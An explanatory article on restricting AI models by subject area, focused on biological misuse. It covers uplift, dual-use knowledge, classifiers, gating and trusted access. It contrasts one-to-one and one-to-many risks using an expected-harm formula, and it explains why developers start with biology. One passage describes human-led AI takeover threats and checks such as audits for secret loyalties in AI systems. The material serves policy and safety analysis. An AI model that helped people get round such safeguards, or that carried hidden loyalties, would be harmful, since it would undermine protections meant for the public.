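# Restricting AI capabilities by domain: biological misuse as the first case, and the difference between one-to-one and one-to-many risks

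## What does it mean to restrict an AI capability in one domain?

A domain-targeted restriction limits what an AI system will do in one subject area and leaves other areas open. Companies and policy researchers have proposed such restrictions for a few fields where misuse could do very large harm, and they usually name biology first. These restrictions are a middle course between releasing a capable model to everyone without special limits and withholding the whole model.

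Claude Fable 5.2, which the US company Anthropic released in November 2026, is the strongest AI model open to the public, and it works under a restriction of this kind. It will explain a clause in a lease or find the bug in a payroll script, but if the same user asks a detailed virology question, an automated check will probably flag the request and pass it to Claude Opus 5, a less capable model. A notice explains the switch, and a label shows which model wrote the answer. Passing a request to a weaker model instead of refusing it is called a fallback. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* lists virology, toxicology, drug design and molecular design among the topics that often cause a fallback, and advises against using Fable for professional biology research. Requests for offensive hacking techniques also go to a weaker model, as does a narrow set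 of requests about building large AI systems.

### Uplift and dual use

Uplift is how much more a person can do with an AI system than with other sources alone. A model that repeats a textbook paragraph on how viruses copy themselves gives no uplift, because the textbook is in the library. When Anthropic launched the first Fable model in June 2026, it described the danger as information or advice that helps someone cause serious harm and that they could not have found with, for example, a search engine. Some writers use the word more loosely. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) defines capability uplift as the ability of AI systems to carry out complex research tasks faster and with less human expertise, without comparing them with other sources. The stricter sense is more useful for designing restrictions, because blocking what any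 library holds inconveniences users and prevents very little harm.

Researchers try to measure uplift by giving one group of people an AI system and another group only the internet, then setting both the same task. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) point out in the *International AI Safety Report* that national security laws and weapons treaties limit what such studies can test or publish. Researchers therefore often use harmless tasks that require similar skills, such as growing low-risk bacteria. The result also depends on who the user is, so no model has a single amount of uplift that a regulator could look up. According to Chan and colleagues, a person acting alone mainly gains information and help with troubleshooting. A government programme starts from a much higher level and so may gain less in relative terms, though even a modest gain could matter more there.

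Knowledge or a tool is dual-use when it serves both beneficial and harmful ends. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of live vaccines, whose makers must grow the pathogen the vaccine protects against. Another example is captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, which scientists developed after isolating components of snake venom that sharply lower blood pressure. A toxicologist's question about venom may be identical to a poisoner's. Anthropic adds that sophisticated attackers know this and present dangerous work as ordinary research. A filter with only the question to judge by will either let some dangerous requests through or block some legitimate ones. The misuse-use tradeoff is the relation between how much misuse a restriction prevents and how much legitimate use it blocks.

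### Language models and biological design tools

Discussions of biological misuse cover two kinds of AI model. General-purpose language models, such as Claude or ChatGPT, are trained mostly on text and accept questions on nearly any subject. Biological design tools are AI models trained on biological data to predict or design molecules, genes or organisms. RFdiffusion, for instance, generates new protein structures to fit a function the user specifies. Evo 2 was trained on about nine trillion base pairs of DNA from all domains of life and can generate very long new sequences.

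Sandbrink (2023) introduced the term "biological design tools" in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*. Sandbrink argued that language models make existing means of harm accessible to more people, while design tools increase the severity of the worst harm that experts could do.

Unlike a search engine, a language model can combine knowledge from scattered sources, explain it to a non-expert and raise points that the person did not know to ask about. Sandbrink expected later models to act as laboratory assistants too. How much a model could help depends largely on tacit knowledge, the know-how that scientists do not write down. Some of it is muscle memory, such as how to handle a pipette, and a chatbot may do little to teach that. Some of it could be put into words but never has been, and a model could help there. If laboratory work looks more achievable, more people may also attempt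 it, which raises the chance that one of them succeeds.

The argument about design tools concerns people who already have the skills. Evolution may keep natural pathogens from being as harmful as is biologically possible, and a designer with a good enough tool might not face the same limit. Sandbrink considered terrorism with a designed pathogen unlikely, because very few people have the motive and the work would still take significant skill, time and resources. Design tools could also make biological weapons more predictable, which might tempt governments that have left them unused partly because their effects were so uncertain.

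Sandbrink combined the effects of language models and biological design tools in a grid. With neither, only a few actors can cause large-scale harm. Language models alone bring today's capabilities to more people, while design tools alone let those few actors cause greater harm. With both, more people could cause this greater harm.

In 2023 this was largely speculation, as Sandbrink said at the time. There is now evidence for part of the claim about access. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that novices with language models did far better on computer-based biology tasks, often reaching expert level or above. Success on these tasks does not establish that the same people could do the laboratory work. Other experts have since adopted the distinction. More than 50 met in Washington in June 2025, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence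 and Biological Risks* (2026) summarises their discussion in terms of "risk from diffusion" and "risk from amplification". Some participants cautioned that biology's patchy data and variable experiments make it hard to say how quickly AI will increase either risk.

The line between general-purpose models and specialised biological design tools has weakened. Bengio and colleagues report that general-purpose AI agents can now operate specialised biological tools, so a user can run them with plain-language instructions. General models have also begun to do some of the specialised work unaided. Anthropic tested its models on predicting how a genetic change would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell, a useful step in designing gene therapies. Its strongest general models beat dedicated protein models, although the company had not explicitly trained them for the task. Sandbrink had earlier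 suggested that language models given further training on biological data might become the most powerful design tools. A restriction written only for design tools would therefore now miss general models that can do part of the same job, while one written only for chatbots would not cover the design tools.

### Where a developer can place a limit

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members develop the most advanced AI models, sorts measures against biological misuse of AI by function in its *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025). The five functions are capability limitation, behavioural alignment, detection and intervention, access control, and support for defences outside the AI system. The taxonomy covers only severe, large-scale misuse, such as making a biological weapon. The list below follows the first four functions and adds the publication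 of a model's weights, which has no category of its own in the taxonomy.

- Training data. A developer can leave dangerous material out of what the model learns from, as the makers of Evo 2 did with the genomes of viruses known to infect humans. The Forum counts this as capability limitation, together with attempts to erase knowledge after training.
- The model's trained behaviour. Further training can teach a model to decline certain requests, which is the Forum's behavioural alignment, but the underlying knowledge stays in the model.
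- Classifiers around the model. A classifier is a smaller AI system that reads requests or answers and flags those in a restricted category, so that the developer can refuse them or send them to a weaker model.
- Who may use it. Gating means making a capability available only to some users or only under conditions, and the Forum's examples include staged release, blocks on sanctioned countries and identity checks.
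- Whether the weights are public. The weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and once a developer publishes them anyone can run the model, alter it and strip out its safeguards.

A developer can apply the first four measures to one subject at a time. Gating is the clearest example. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The public gets Fable, which has strong safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, while organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos. Programmes that give vetted people or organisations capabilities withheld from the public are called trusted access. This access can be limited to particular fields. In June 2026 Anthropic planned to give selected biologists a version with the biology and chemistry safeguards removed and the cybersecurity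 safeguards still in place.

A developer who publishes a model's weights cannot release its legal knowledge and withhold its virology, unless the model never learned any. The developer also cannot recall the files afterwards. For this reason, *Thoughts on governing catastrophic AI misuse risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that releasing weights should face a different and possibly stricter threshold than offering access through a company's own servers.

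Some of these measures are more established than others. In July 2025 the Frontier Model Forum found refusal training and automated monitoring in the safety frameworks of all its member companies, but it classed identity checks on users as experimental or proposed. By November 2026 Anthropic was taking applications from life scientists, so vetting had become a working practice at one large developer in little more than a year.

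The Forum recommends layering several measures that are unlikely to fail for the same reason, without ranking them. It acknowledges that safeguards on one company's model may become obsolete once other developers train equally capable models without them. This follows from the definition of uplift, because an unguarded rival model becomes one of the "other sources", and safeguards on the first model then prevent much less. The Forum's fifth function therefore covers help for defences that do not depend on any AI model. The main example is synthesis screening, in which makers of synthetic DNA check what customers order and who the customers are.

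### Targeted and general restrictions

A general restriction applies to a whole model. The simplest form is to withhold the model. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, the first model of its class, only to a limited group of cyber defenders and providers of critical software infrastructure. No one else could use it, even for law, accounting or history. Governments can also restrict whole models, as US export controls did that summer with Fable 5 and Mythos 5. DIGIT, a technology news site, reported that Anthropic was preparing to restore worldwide access to Fable 5 once the government had lifted the controls. In a training pause, developers stop building more capable models for a time, so no field gets the benefits or the risks those models would bring.

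The argument for a targeted limit is largely about these drawbacks. Anthropic knew that blocking almost all biology questions in Fable 5 would frustrate legitimate users, but it launched the model that way so that people in other fields could use it. It estimated that waiting for more precise safeguards would have delayed general release by weeks or months. The block denied virologists most of what was new in the model but had almost no effect on programmers.

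Compute thresholds are general in another way, because they attach duties to any model whose training used more than a set amount of computation. A brief from the Frontier Model Forum contrasts them with capability thresholds, which identify particular abilities that could pose an unacceptable risk without safeguards. A capability threshold can be specific to biology, whereas a compute threshold measures only the scale of training. Tech Policy Press' *Biological AI is slipping through Europe's AI law for now* describes the guidelines that say which models count as general-purpose under the EU's AI Act. A model qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 arithmetic operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. Some biological models exceed the compute figure but still appear to fall outside the Act's rules for general-purpose models, because they do not produce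 language.

General restrictions, such as a pause or a withheld model, also cover hazards that no one has thought to test for. Targeted limits don't, since a biology classifier, for example, covers only the biological hazards that its designers managed to describe.

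## How do one-to-one and one-to-many risks differ?

One-to-one and one-to-many risks differ in how many people a single successful act can harm, which gives designers of a targeted limit one basis for choosing which hazards to cover. In a one-to-one risk, each act by one person harms one victim or a few, and total harm grows with the number of acts. An example is someone using a chatbot to write threatening messages to a former partner. In a one-to-many risk, a single successful act by one person or a small group can harm very many people, as the deliberate release of a contagious pathogen could. These labels are descriptive rather than established terms, and there is no agreed boundary between them.

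The distinction between one-to-one and one-to-many risks concerns how many victims each attack has. "One-to-many" could also describe how AI spreads ability, since one developer can release a model that helps any number of users. Ability spreads most freely through published weights, which, as Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* points out, anybody in the world can download. This spread affects how many people could attack, but a model with a million users might help each of them do only minor harm.

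### Expected harm

Expected harm is the average harm across everything that might happen, weighted by how likely each outcome is. For one AI capability over one year, a simple formula gives the extra harm:

expected extra harm = would-be attackers × rise in each one's chance of success × victims per success

The middle term, uplift, is how much AI raises an offender's probability of success. If an offender would succeed 2% of the time without AI and 3% of the time with it, the uplift is 1 in 100. The numbers in the following example are invented.

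| | One-to-one risk | One-to-many risk |
|---|---|---|
| Would-be attackers | 10,000 | 100 |
| Rise in each one's chance of success | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Victims per success | 1 | 1,000,000 |
| Expected extra victims | 100 | 10,000 |
| Expected extra victims if a restriction stops 90% | 10 | 1,000 |

The one-to-many risk involves far fewer attackers, and AI helps each of them far less, yet its expected harm is a hundred times greater. If a restriction stopped 90% of that harm, the remainder would still be ten times the unrestricted one-to-one risk. A filter that stopped only 1% of the extra catastrophic attacks would prevent 100 expected victims, as many as a perfect filter against one-to-one crimes would.

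These averages don't show how differently the two risks would play out from year to year. In the one-to-one case, about 100 extra crimes succeed each year, and if the offenders act independently, the count will seldom fall outside the range of 80 to 120. In the one-to-many case, there is about a 1% chance each year that an attack succeeds because of AI, and the restriction cuts that chance to 0.1%. The chance of going ten years with no such attack is about 90% without the restriction and 99% with it, so a regulator who saw none in that time would learn almost nothing about whether the restriction had worked.

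Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, makes a fuller version of this calculation, using past cases, interviews with experts and forecasts. It covers only epidemics that kill more than 10,000 people and are caused by one to five people acting without direction from a state or a terrorist organisation. Righetti puts the baseline chance of such an epidemic at about 0.15% a year. If AI systems came to coach many more people through the laboratory work and the planning, and nobody added safeguards, the chance would be about 1.0% a year. Expected deaths would rise from about 2,000 a year to 14,000.

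These estimates are very uncertain. Righetti's 90% range for the second figure runs from 1,200 to 305,000 deaths a year. Six subject experts and five forecasters with strong records reviewed the work and gave their own estimates. In their median estimates, the annual chance of an epidemic rises from 0.1% to 0.6%, and expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 8,000.

The simple formula also treats the number of would-be attackers as fixed. Like Sandbrink, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) points out that more people may try if AI makes the work look achievable. In Righetti's scenario with AI coaching, the share who would try in a given year similarly doubles among people who have the ability but no laboratory doctorate, although it stays far below one in a million. The number of victims per successful attack could also rise if design tools made the worst pathogens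 worse.

### Learning from repeated harm

Societies handle most one-to-one harms after they have begun. A victim of fraud complains, the bank notices a pattern, the police arrest someone, and an AI company bans the account and adjusts its filters. This comes too late to spare the first victims, but what is learned from their cases helps protect other people. A company can also compare the number of incidents before and after a change, and relax a rule that has made no difference.

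Biological attacks offer little of that kind of evidence. Steph Batalis, a research fellow at CSET, says in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* that cybersecurity researchers have a huge sample of successes and failures to study, whereas there have been fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks in history. That makes it hard to establish whether the main barrier has been lack of knowledge or something else. According to Second Thoughts' *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, only one bioterrorist attack since the 1980s, the 2001 anthrax letters, has killed anyone.

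The usual institutions may act too late to prevent a single vast harm. An account ban can prevent a second attack, but the first would already have caused the disaster. A prison sentence may not deter someone who expects to die, and no court could make one attacker compensate a million victims. A contagious agent spreads without further help from the attacker, while detection, vaccination and treatment require people to organise quickly on a large scale. For this reason Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argues in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that preventive safeguards will have to be the main line of defence until technology improves the defender's position.

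Police can still prevent an attack, but only if they detect the preparation before anyone is harmed. Amodei expects that even an attacker guided by AI would need weeks or months, and in that time purchases or conversations might reveal the plan. An attack that took only an afternoon would leave much less evidence to find.

To prevent an attack that kills a million people, regulators must restrict people before one has happened, while the historical record probably still looks reassuring. *Out-of-distribution Bioattacks* (jefftk, 2023) considers estimating the danger from past attacks and notes that even the deadliest, on 11 September 2001, killed about 3,000 people. Averaging over such attacks would put the risk of a million deaths close to zero, but they cannot set an upper limit on the harm if AI gives people an ability that no earlier attacker had.

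### Motive and ability

Amodei's essay also explains why AI might make one-to-many attacks more likely even if people become no more violent. Killing on a large scale takes both motive and ability. So far the ability has required years of training, and Amodei suggests that ability and motive may even be negatively correlated. Someone able to release a plague probably has a doctorate in molecular biology, a promising career, a disciplined personality and a lot to lose. Such people seldom want to kill large numbers of strangers. A disturbed loner might want to, but he has the ability to carry out a shooting, not to release a plague.

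There have been exceptions. Theodore Kaczynski, the mathematician known as the Unabomber, evaded capture for nearly 20 years. Bruce Ivins, a biodefence researcher, seems to have been behind the anthrax letters. The cult Aum Shinrikyo had skilled members and killed 14 people with the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995. None of them used a contagious agent in these attacks. Amodei thinks this is because making or obtaining one was beyond even their abilities.

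An AI system that could guide an average person through the whole process would give that person the ability without the training and discipline that used to come with it. In the formula, the person's chance of success would rise from practically nil to something like a trained virologist's. Amodei would bet against attacks happening as soon as they become possible, but he worries about the total risk over millions of people and several years, because even a very rare motive "only has to materialize once".

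Righetti estimates that AI coaching raises the number of people who could engineer a virus from about 89,000 to 981,000. This elevenfold growth accounts for most of the estimated increase in risk, even though hardly any of the newly able people would ever try.

Amodei thinks the best objection, which he has rarely seen anyone raise, is that the people with the motive may not want to use a biological weapon. An attack could well infect the attacker, wouldn't satisfy military-style fantasies, and is hard to aim at particular people. It would also take months of patience, which most disturbed individuals lack. Amodei considers this reluctance too flimsy a protection to rely on. Motives can change for any reason, and ideological terrorists, such as the 11 September hijackers, have put a lot of time and effort into their attacks.

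The United States alone produces nearly 10,000 doctorates a year in the biological and biomedical sciences, as Transformer notes, yet biological attacks remain extremely rare. Amodei's account would predict this, since people with the skill seldom have the motive. We can infer much less from the rarity of attacks about people who have the motive but lack the skill.

Most of the biosecurity experts whom Transformer interviewed worried more about sophisticated actors than about novices, which is a more serious problem for Amodei's argument. A disgruntled virology postdoc with AI help is more likely to succeed than an untrained person with the same help. If these experts are right, much of the extra danger comes from a small group who already had most of the ability, and it matters less that AI could give people ability without training. Amodei thinks AI might enable this group to do harm on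 a larger scale, but his essay is mainly about the much larger number of people with no expertise.

Whether AI has changed terrorism much is also disputed. *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats*, an article from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, finds limited evidence that AI significantly improves attackers' operational capability, though it can make some of their activities more efficient. This finding does not refute Amodei's claim, which is partly a forecast about stronger models. How much AI helps attackers has to be measured, and the argument about motive and ability cannot settle it.

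### A scale or two kinds?

Much misuse falls between the one-to-one and one-to-many extremes. Mass fraud is hard to classify because its total harm can be very large. Suppose an AI system lets one swindler send messages to a million people, and one in a thousand pays. The swindler then has 1,000 victims, but the harm still comes from repetition. Each victim has to be deceived separately, the first losses produce complaints while there is time to warn others, and one arrest can stop the rest. To cover such cases, the formula needs another factor, the number of attempts per attacker. AI may increase that number far more than it increases the chance that any one attempt succeeds.

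Some cyberattacks spread by themselves. The WannaCry worm of 2017 copied itself between computers around the world without further action by its makers, so it was one-to-many in the sense that one act had many victims. Amodei still ranks cyberattacks below biological ones, because they are much less likely to kill people and because defenders have at least some hope of keeping up. The second reason is open to dispute. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, collected nine arguments that attackers have the advantage in cyber conflict and nine that defenders do.

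Many biological attacks would not spread. Anthrax does not normally pass from person to person, and the 2001 anthrax letters killed five people. Righetti's estimates therefore leave out such attacks, which need a separate analysis. Second Thoughts lists other incidents that caused no deaths, including a *Salmonella* attack meant to influence a local election and two attempts to send ricin by post. Whether an attack is biological is only a rough guide to how many people it could harm, and a restriction aimed strictly at one-to-many risks would cover much less than all of biology.

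Conventional terrorism falls between one-to-one and one-to-many risks. Ryan Brobst of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies argues in *Overlooking the obvious* (Breaking Defense, 2026) that AI companies have concentrated on weapons of mass destruction and neglected guns and explosives, which terrorists already use to kill thousands of people every year. He compares the Boston Marathon bombing, which killed 5 people, to the Oklahoma City bombing, which killed 168. Much of the difference came from knowledge, planning and logistics, and AI can help with all three. Law enforcement described the January 2025 explosion of a Tesla Cybertruck in Las Vegas as the first known case of someone using ChatGPT to help build an explosive device.

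Brobst wants companies to weigh a threat's probability as well as its magnitude, as the expected-harm formula does. In an invented example with 1,000 attackers, a rise of 1 in 100 in each attacker's chance of success, and 50 victims per success, the expected number of victims is 500. That is more than the one-to-one risk in the table and much less than the one-to-many risk. The formula doesn't require two categories, so any dividing line, such as Righetti's figure of 10,000 deaths for an epidemic, is a choice.

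Two other things can change more abruptly than the number of victims: whether the harm keeps growing after the attacker stops acting, and whether institutions see many small cases before they face a large one. A bomb does its damage at once, and investigators can learn from a long record of earlier bombs. A computer worm keeps spreading, but small outbreaks are common and defenders study them. An engineered epidemic would keep growing and have almost no smaller precedents. The case for restricting an ability in advance is strongest where the harm would keep growing and there are few smaller cases to learn from. Counting possible victims is a rough way to find such risks.

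### Small probabilities and very large harms

If a possible harm is large enough, multiplying it by its probability can make almost any restriction look worthwhile, however small that probability is. Philosophers call the extreme form of this problem Pascal's mugging. An unarmed stranger demands your wallet and threatens an unimaginable disaster if you refuse. However little you believe the threat, the stranger can name a disaster so large that the same calculation favors handing over the wallet.

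The comparison in the invented example depends heavily on one uncertain number, which is how much AI raises each catastrophic attacker's chance of success. If the increase were 1 in a million instead of 1 in 10,000, the two risks in the table would be equal at 100 expected victims. If it were 1 in 100 million, the catastrophic risk would be one expected victim. No experiment could tell these values apart, so people can choose the one that suits their case. Second Thoughts argues that advocacy organisations have incentives to focus on worst cases, and that this is a big reason public discussion treats AI-enabled biological weapons as closer than practitioners do.

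One reply is that the probabilities in serious estimates are not tiny. If Righetti's figure of 1.0% a year stayed constant, the chance of at least one such epidemic within a decade would be nearly 10%. Even the bottom of the range, 0.15% a year, comes to about 1.5% over ten years, and people insure their homes against risks of about that size. The harm doesn't have to be fantastical either. Righetti's central estimate is 2.5 million deaths if an epidemic takes hold, which is fewer than Covid-19 killed. These estimates still depend on judgement, but a critic can challenge each factor separately, which is impossible with the mugger's threat.

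The objection has more force against the discussion of mirror life in Amodei's essay. Mirror life means organisms built from mirror images of the molecules that all known living things use. A group of prominent scientists warned in 2024 that such organisms could be extremely dangerous. According to the accompanying report, someone could plausibly create mirror bacteria within one to a few decades. Amodei accepts that such risks are obscure and might seem unlikely, but argues that the size of the consequences is enough to make them a first-class concern, without giving a probability that critics could examine.

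Another reply is to apply the same multiplication to the harm a restriction might do. A restriction that slows work on vaccines, for example, also carries a small chance of a very large loss. In the worked example, a restriction that stops 90% of the catastrophic risk prevents 9,000 expected victims, so it is worth having only if its own expected harm is lower than that. Because the method limits how much harm a restriction can do and still be justified, I don't think the objection defeats it. The objection does count against restrictions that would be justified at the top of a very wide range, such as Righetti's, but not near the bottom.

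Smaller harms still matter when a one-to-many risk is large. War on the Rocks, a national security publication, argues that companies should also monitor for abuse that is far less than existential, and that policy should aim to mitigate the risk, since nobody can eliminate it without giving up the technology's benefits.

### Misuse by the many and by the powerful

Buck Shlegeris, who heads the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues that people use the word "misuse" for two fundamentally different threats, distinguished by who commits it. In the first, AI greatly increases the harm that weak actors can do, without helping defenders enough to make up for it. The usual example is terrorists who use AI to make a biological weapon they could not otherwise make. In the second, people who are already powerful use AI to gain far more power over everyone else. A head of government might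 use AI to overthrow the constitution and then keep the population under constant surveillance, or the chief executive of an AI company might use its systems to seize control.

Both threats are one-to-many, since a few people could harm millions, but they need different remedies. Refusal training and the removal of dangerous training data can hinder a terrorist among a company's customers. Those measures do little against the company's own leaders, or a government that takes over the system, because they would have full authority to use it. Shlegeris recommends addressing that threat with more transparency about what AI companies are doing and better security against insiders. He objects that companies and researchers talk as if work on the terrorist threat dealt with misuse in general, which could leave the more serious threat neglected.

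Refusals may also help somewhat against insiders. A chief executive planning a takeover would need a version of the model without safeguards, and a company could require several people to approve access to it. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* proposes further checks, including audits for secret loyalties in AI systems and a rule that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers. Amodei treats the seizure of power separately from destruction by individuals. He says the seizure of power probably deserves substantially more worry, and he lists AI companies among those who might attempt it.

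The remedies for the two risks can conflict. *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, says that people who fear small actors worry about AI being decentralised, while people who fear large ones worry about it being centralised. Restricting access to a capability keeps it from terrorists but leaves it with the company, the government and anyone they approve. Forethought recommends sharing the most advanced systems among multiple stakeholders, which is hard to do while keeping a whole model secret. Restricting only dangerous biology causes less conflict because the public can still use the rest of the model.

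## Why is biology proposed as the first domain?

Amodei writes that much of his argument also applies to cyberattacks, chemical weapons and nuclear technology, but he calls biology "by far the area I'm most worried about" because biological attacks could be so destructive and are so hard to defend against. AI companies and security researchers give further reasons, some of which apply only to contagious agents.

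### The reasons for starting with biology

Disease has caused the largest death tolls in human history. Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017) note in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* that the 1918 influenza killed more than 50 million people, and that smallpox killed perhaps ten times as many in the twentieth century. Those outbreaks were natural, so they aren't evidence of whether a terrorist could start one, but they show how much harm a contagious disease can do once it is spreading. Amodei thinks a major attack could cause millions of casualties or more. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, also mentions millions of deaths as a possible result of a new and highly transmissible agent.

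Another reason for starting with biology, separate from the scale of harm, is that an attack could spread. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) argues that the effects of an attack with a virus could reach far beyond the initial target, which makes it different in kind from weapons with local effects.

Defences against biological attack are slow to develop by comparison. Amodei supports better early-warning systems, research on disinfecting indoor air, improved protective equipment and faster vaccines, but he expects little from them in the near term. In *AI and the Evolution of Biological National Security Risks* (2024), the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, found that experts disagree about how likely bioterrorism is, but disagree less about the weakness of American defences. CNAS wrote that Covid-19 had exposed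 the government's inability to contain a major outbreak, and that the country had made limited progress since.

The harm is also impossible to undo. A bank can refund a victim of fraud, and a company can often restore a hacked server from a backup, but nobody can reverse an epidemic. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) therefore rejects waiting to see whether a biological attack occurs before deciding how strong the safeguards should be.

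Another reason is that scarce materials may be less of a barrier in biology than they were for nuclear weapons. Amodei quotes an essay written about 25 years earlier by the computer scientist Bill Joy, who observed that nuclear weapons had required protected information and raw materials so rare that they were effectively unavailable. Joy predicted that dangerous uses of genetics would need neither rare materials nor large facilities. Anthropic similarly argues that advances in biotechnology may have lowered some of the material barriers that used to serve as a passive defence. If materials hold back fewer people, lack of knowledge has to hold back more of them, and language models supply knowledge. OpenAI says that the need for access to laboratories and sensitive materials is still a barrier, though not an absolute one. Amodei would also like the law to require synthesis screening, which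 US federal law did not do when he wrote in January 2026, but he regards screening as a complement to AI safeguards rather than a substitute for them.

Biology also has institutions that already limit dangerous work. Amodei is sceptical about most international cooperation on AI but thinks biological weapons may be an exception, because treaties already prohibit their development and even dictatorships do not want massive bioterrorist attacks. Many scientists are also used to scrutiny. Millett and Snyder-Beattie describe how controversial experiments on H5N1 influenza started a debate about the risks of such research, and how the firm Gryphon Scientific then assessed its risks and benefits in detail. A virologist asked for credentials before using an AI tool will probably find the request more familiar than a programmer would. This reason is weaker than the others because it concerns how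 easily a restriction could be introduced, not how much harm it would prevent. The existing oversight also has gaps. CNAS says that policymakers have historically underrated the risks from the routine work of well-meaning scientists, even as dangerous laboratory incidents have become more frequent.

### How other kinds of misuse compare

OpenAI's framework contains an explicit test for choosing domains. The company tracks a capability most closely, and prepares safeguards for it, if the risk meets five criteria:

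- Plausible: OpenAI can identify a causal path from the AI capability to severe harm.
- Measurable: tests can follow the capability as it grows.
- Severe: the harm could reach thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
- Net new: people could not do this harm, at the same scale or cost, with the tools available in about 2021.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or no feasible measure can prevent it from following.

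Three areas passed the test in April 2025: biology and chemistry (which OpenAI treats as one category), cybersecurity, and AI systems that speed up AI research. Biology is therefore on a short list, but the test does not rank it first. The table below compares five kinds of misuse on the reasons people give for starting with biology. Its entries are rough judgements about typical cases.

| Kind of misuse | Possible harm from one act | Spreads without the attacker | Response afterwards | Control of materials |
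|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contagious biological agent | Millions of deaths | Yes | Slow | Partial |
| Chemical weapon | Many deaths near the release | No | Slow for those exposed, but the harm stays local | Partial |
| Nuclear weapon | A city destroyed | No | Very little possible | Strong |
| Cyberattack | Mostly economic damage | Sometimes | Defenders may keep up | None |
| Persuasion | Gradual, hard to measure | Sometimes | Disputed | None |

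Chemical weapons are the closest comparison to biological weapons. Both can kill people without warning, but a chemical does not multiply in its victims. OpenAI builds safeguards against both and prioritizes biological tests because the worst biological threats are more severe. Biological agents that do not spread between people, such as anthrax, belong closer to the table's chemical row than to its contagious row.

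A nuclear weapon would do more immediate damage than any other single act in the table. It ranks lower as a target for AI restrictions because other barriers to building one are strong. OpenAI points out that a working weapon requires fissile material, specialised equipment and expertise that governments keep classified. Companies also have difficulty testing the risk because their staff cannot fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. In 2025 OpenAI therefore moved nuclear and radiological risks to a list of subjects for further research, while continuing to train its models to refuse high-risk questions about building weapons.

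Cyberattacks need no special materials and are easy to repeat, but they are much less likely to kill people than biological attacks. That could change if AI made attacks on physical systems easier. OpenAI's highest cybersecurity threshold covers models that could find and carry out attacks on well-defended systems without human help, and the company warns that using such models to hack military or industrial systems could lead to catastrophe.

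Persuasion is the hardest domain to classify. OpenAI dropped it from its Preparedness Framework in 2025, saying that it did not fit the definition of severe harm and that many of its problems need solutions across society. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, disputes this in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. Mowshowitz accepts that a company can reasonably leave out harms that people can deal with after they start, but objects that persuasion may not be one of them, because people won over by an AI system would no longer want to undo the effect. Deciding whether a harm is "irremediable" therefore takes considerable judgement. Even so, nobody can yet describe a severe persuasion disaster as concretely as an epidemic, so it is hard to say what a restriction should block.

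A contagious agent is unusual because it could cause enormous harm, its materials are only partly controlled, and it keeps spreading while defenders organise. Biology is not the most dangerous domain on every measure, since a nuclear weapon destroys more at once and a cyberattack needs fewer materials. Restricting AI can add the most protection where other barriers are weak and the possible harm is still very large.

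### How biology became a company priority

In July 2023 Amodei told a US Senate committee that there was a "substantial risk" that within two to three years AI would greatly widen the range of people able to carry out a large-scale biological attack. A year later CNAS judged that AI had so far had a marginal effect on biological risk. The largest American developers tightened their safeguards in 2025, while it was still uncertain how much their models could help an attacker.

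Anthropic acted first, in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections called AI Safety Level 3. Anthropic had trained earlier models to refuse dangerous requests about weapons. The new level added classifiers, along with more than 100 security controls to protect the model's weights from theft. *Activating ASL-3 Protections* explains that Anthropic could no longer confidently rule out the danger, though it had not established that Opus 4 needed these protections. It also wanted to test and refine them before they became necessary.

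The protections were limited to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, with biology as a major initial focus. They aimed to stop extended help with a whole weapons project rather than to block single facts that anyone could easily look up. Anthropic acknowledged that the classifiers might sometimes block such facts anyway and might also interrupt legitimate work. It reserved the right to loosen the protections if further testing showed that the model did not need them.

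OpenAI followed a similar course. In June 2025 it warned that it expected its upcoming models to reach its "High" capability level in biology. A model at that level could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI defines a novice as someone with basic technical training in a relevant field. The company planned to give the public only general answers to many dual-use questions and to develop fuller access for vetted institutions.

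The following month OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, which carries out tasks on a computer for its user. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent system card*, the safety report published with the product, treats it as High in biology and chemistry but says the company had no definitive evidence that the product met the definition of that rating. Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent* noted that OpenAI had never before given that rating in this area. The rating soon became routine, and the report for OpenAI's *GPT-5* gives it to gpt-5-thinking in nearly the same words. The report for OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5* still applies it to that model and to GPT-5.5.

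Both companies presented these decisions as precautions, so the decisions are not evidence that the models were dangerous. They do show that the companies were willing to accept some false positives and extra running costs to avoid false negatives. Amodei reports that the classifiers account for close to 5% of the cost of running some Anthropic models. He worries that rivals could save money by removing theirs, since no rule required them to keep such safeguards.

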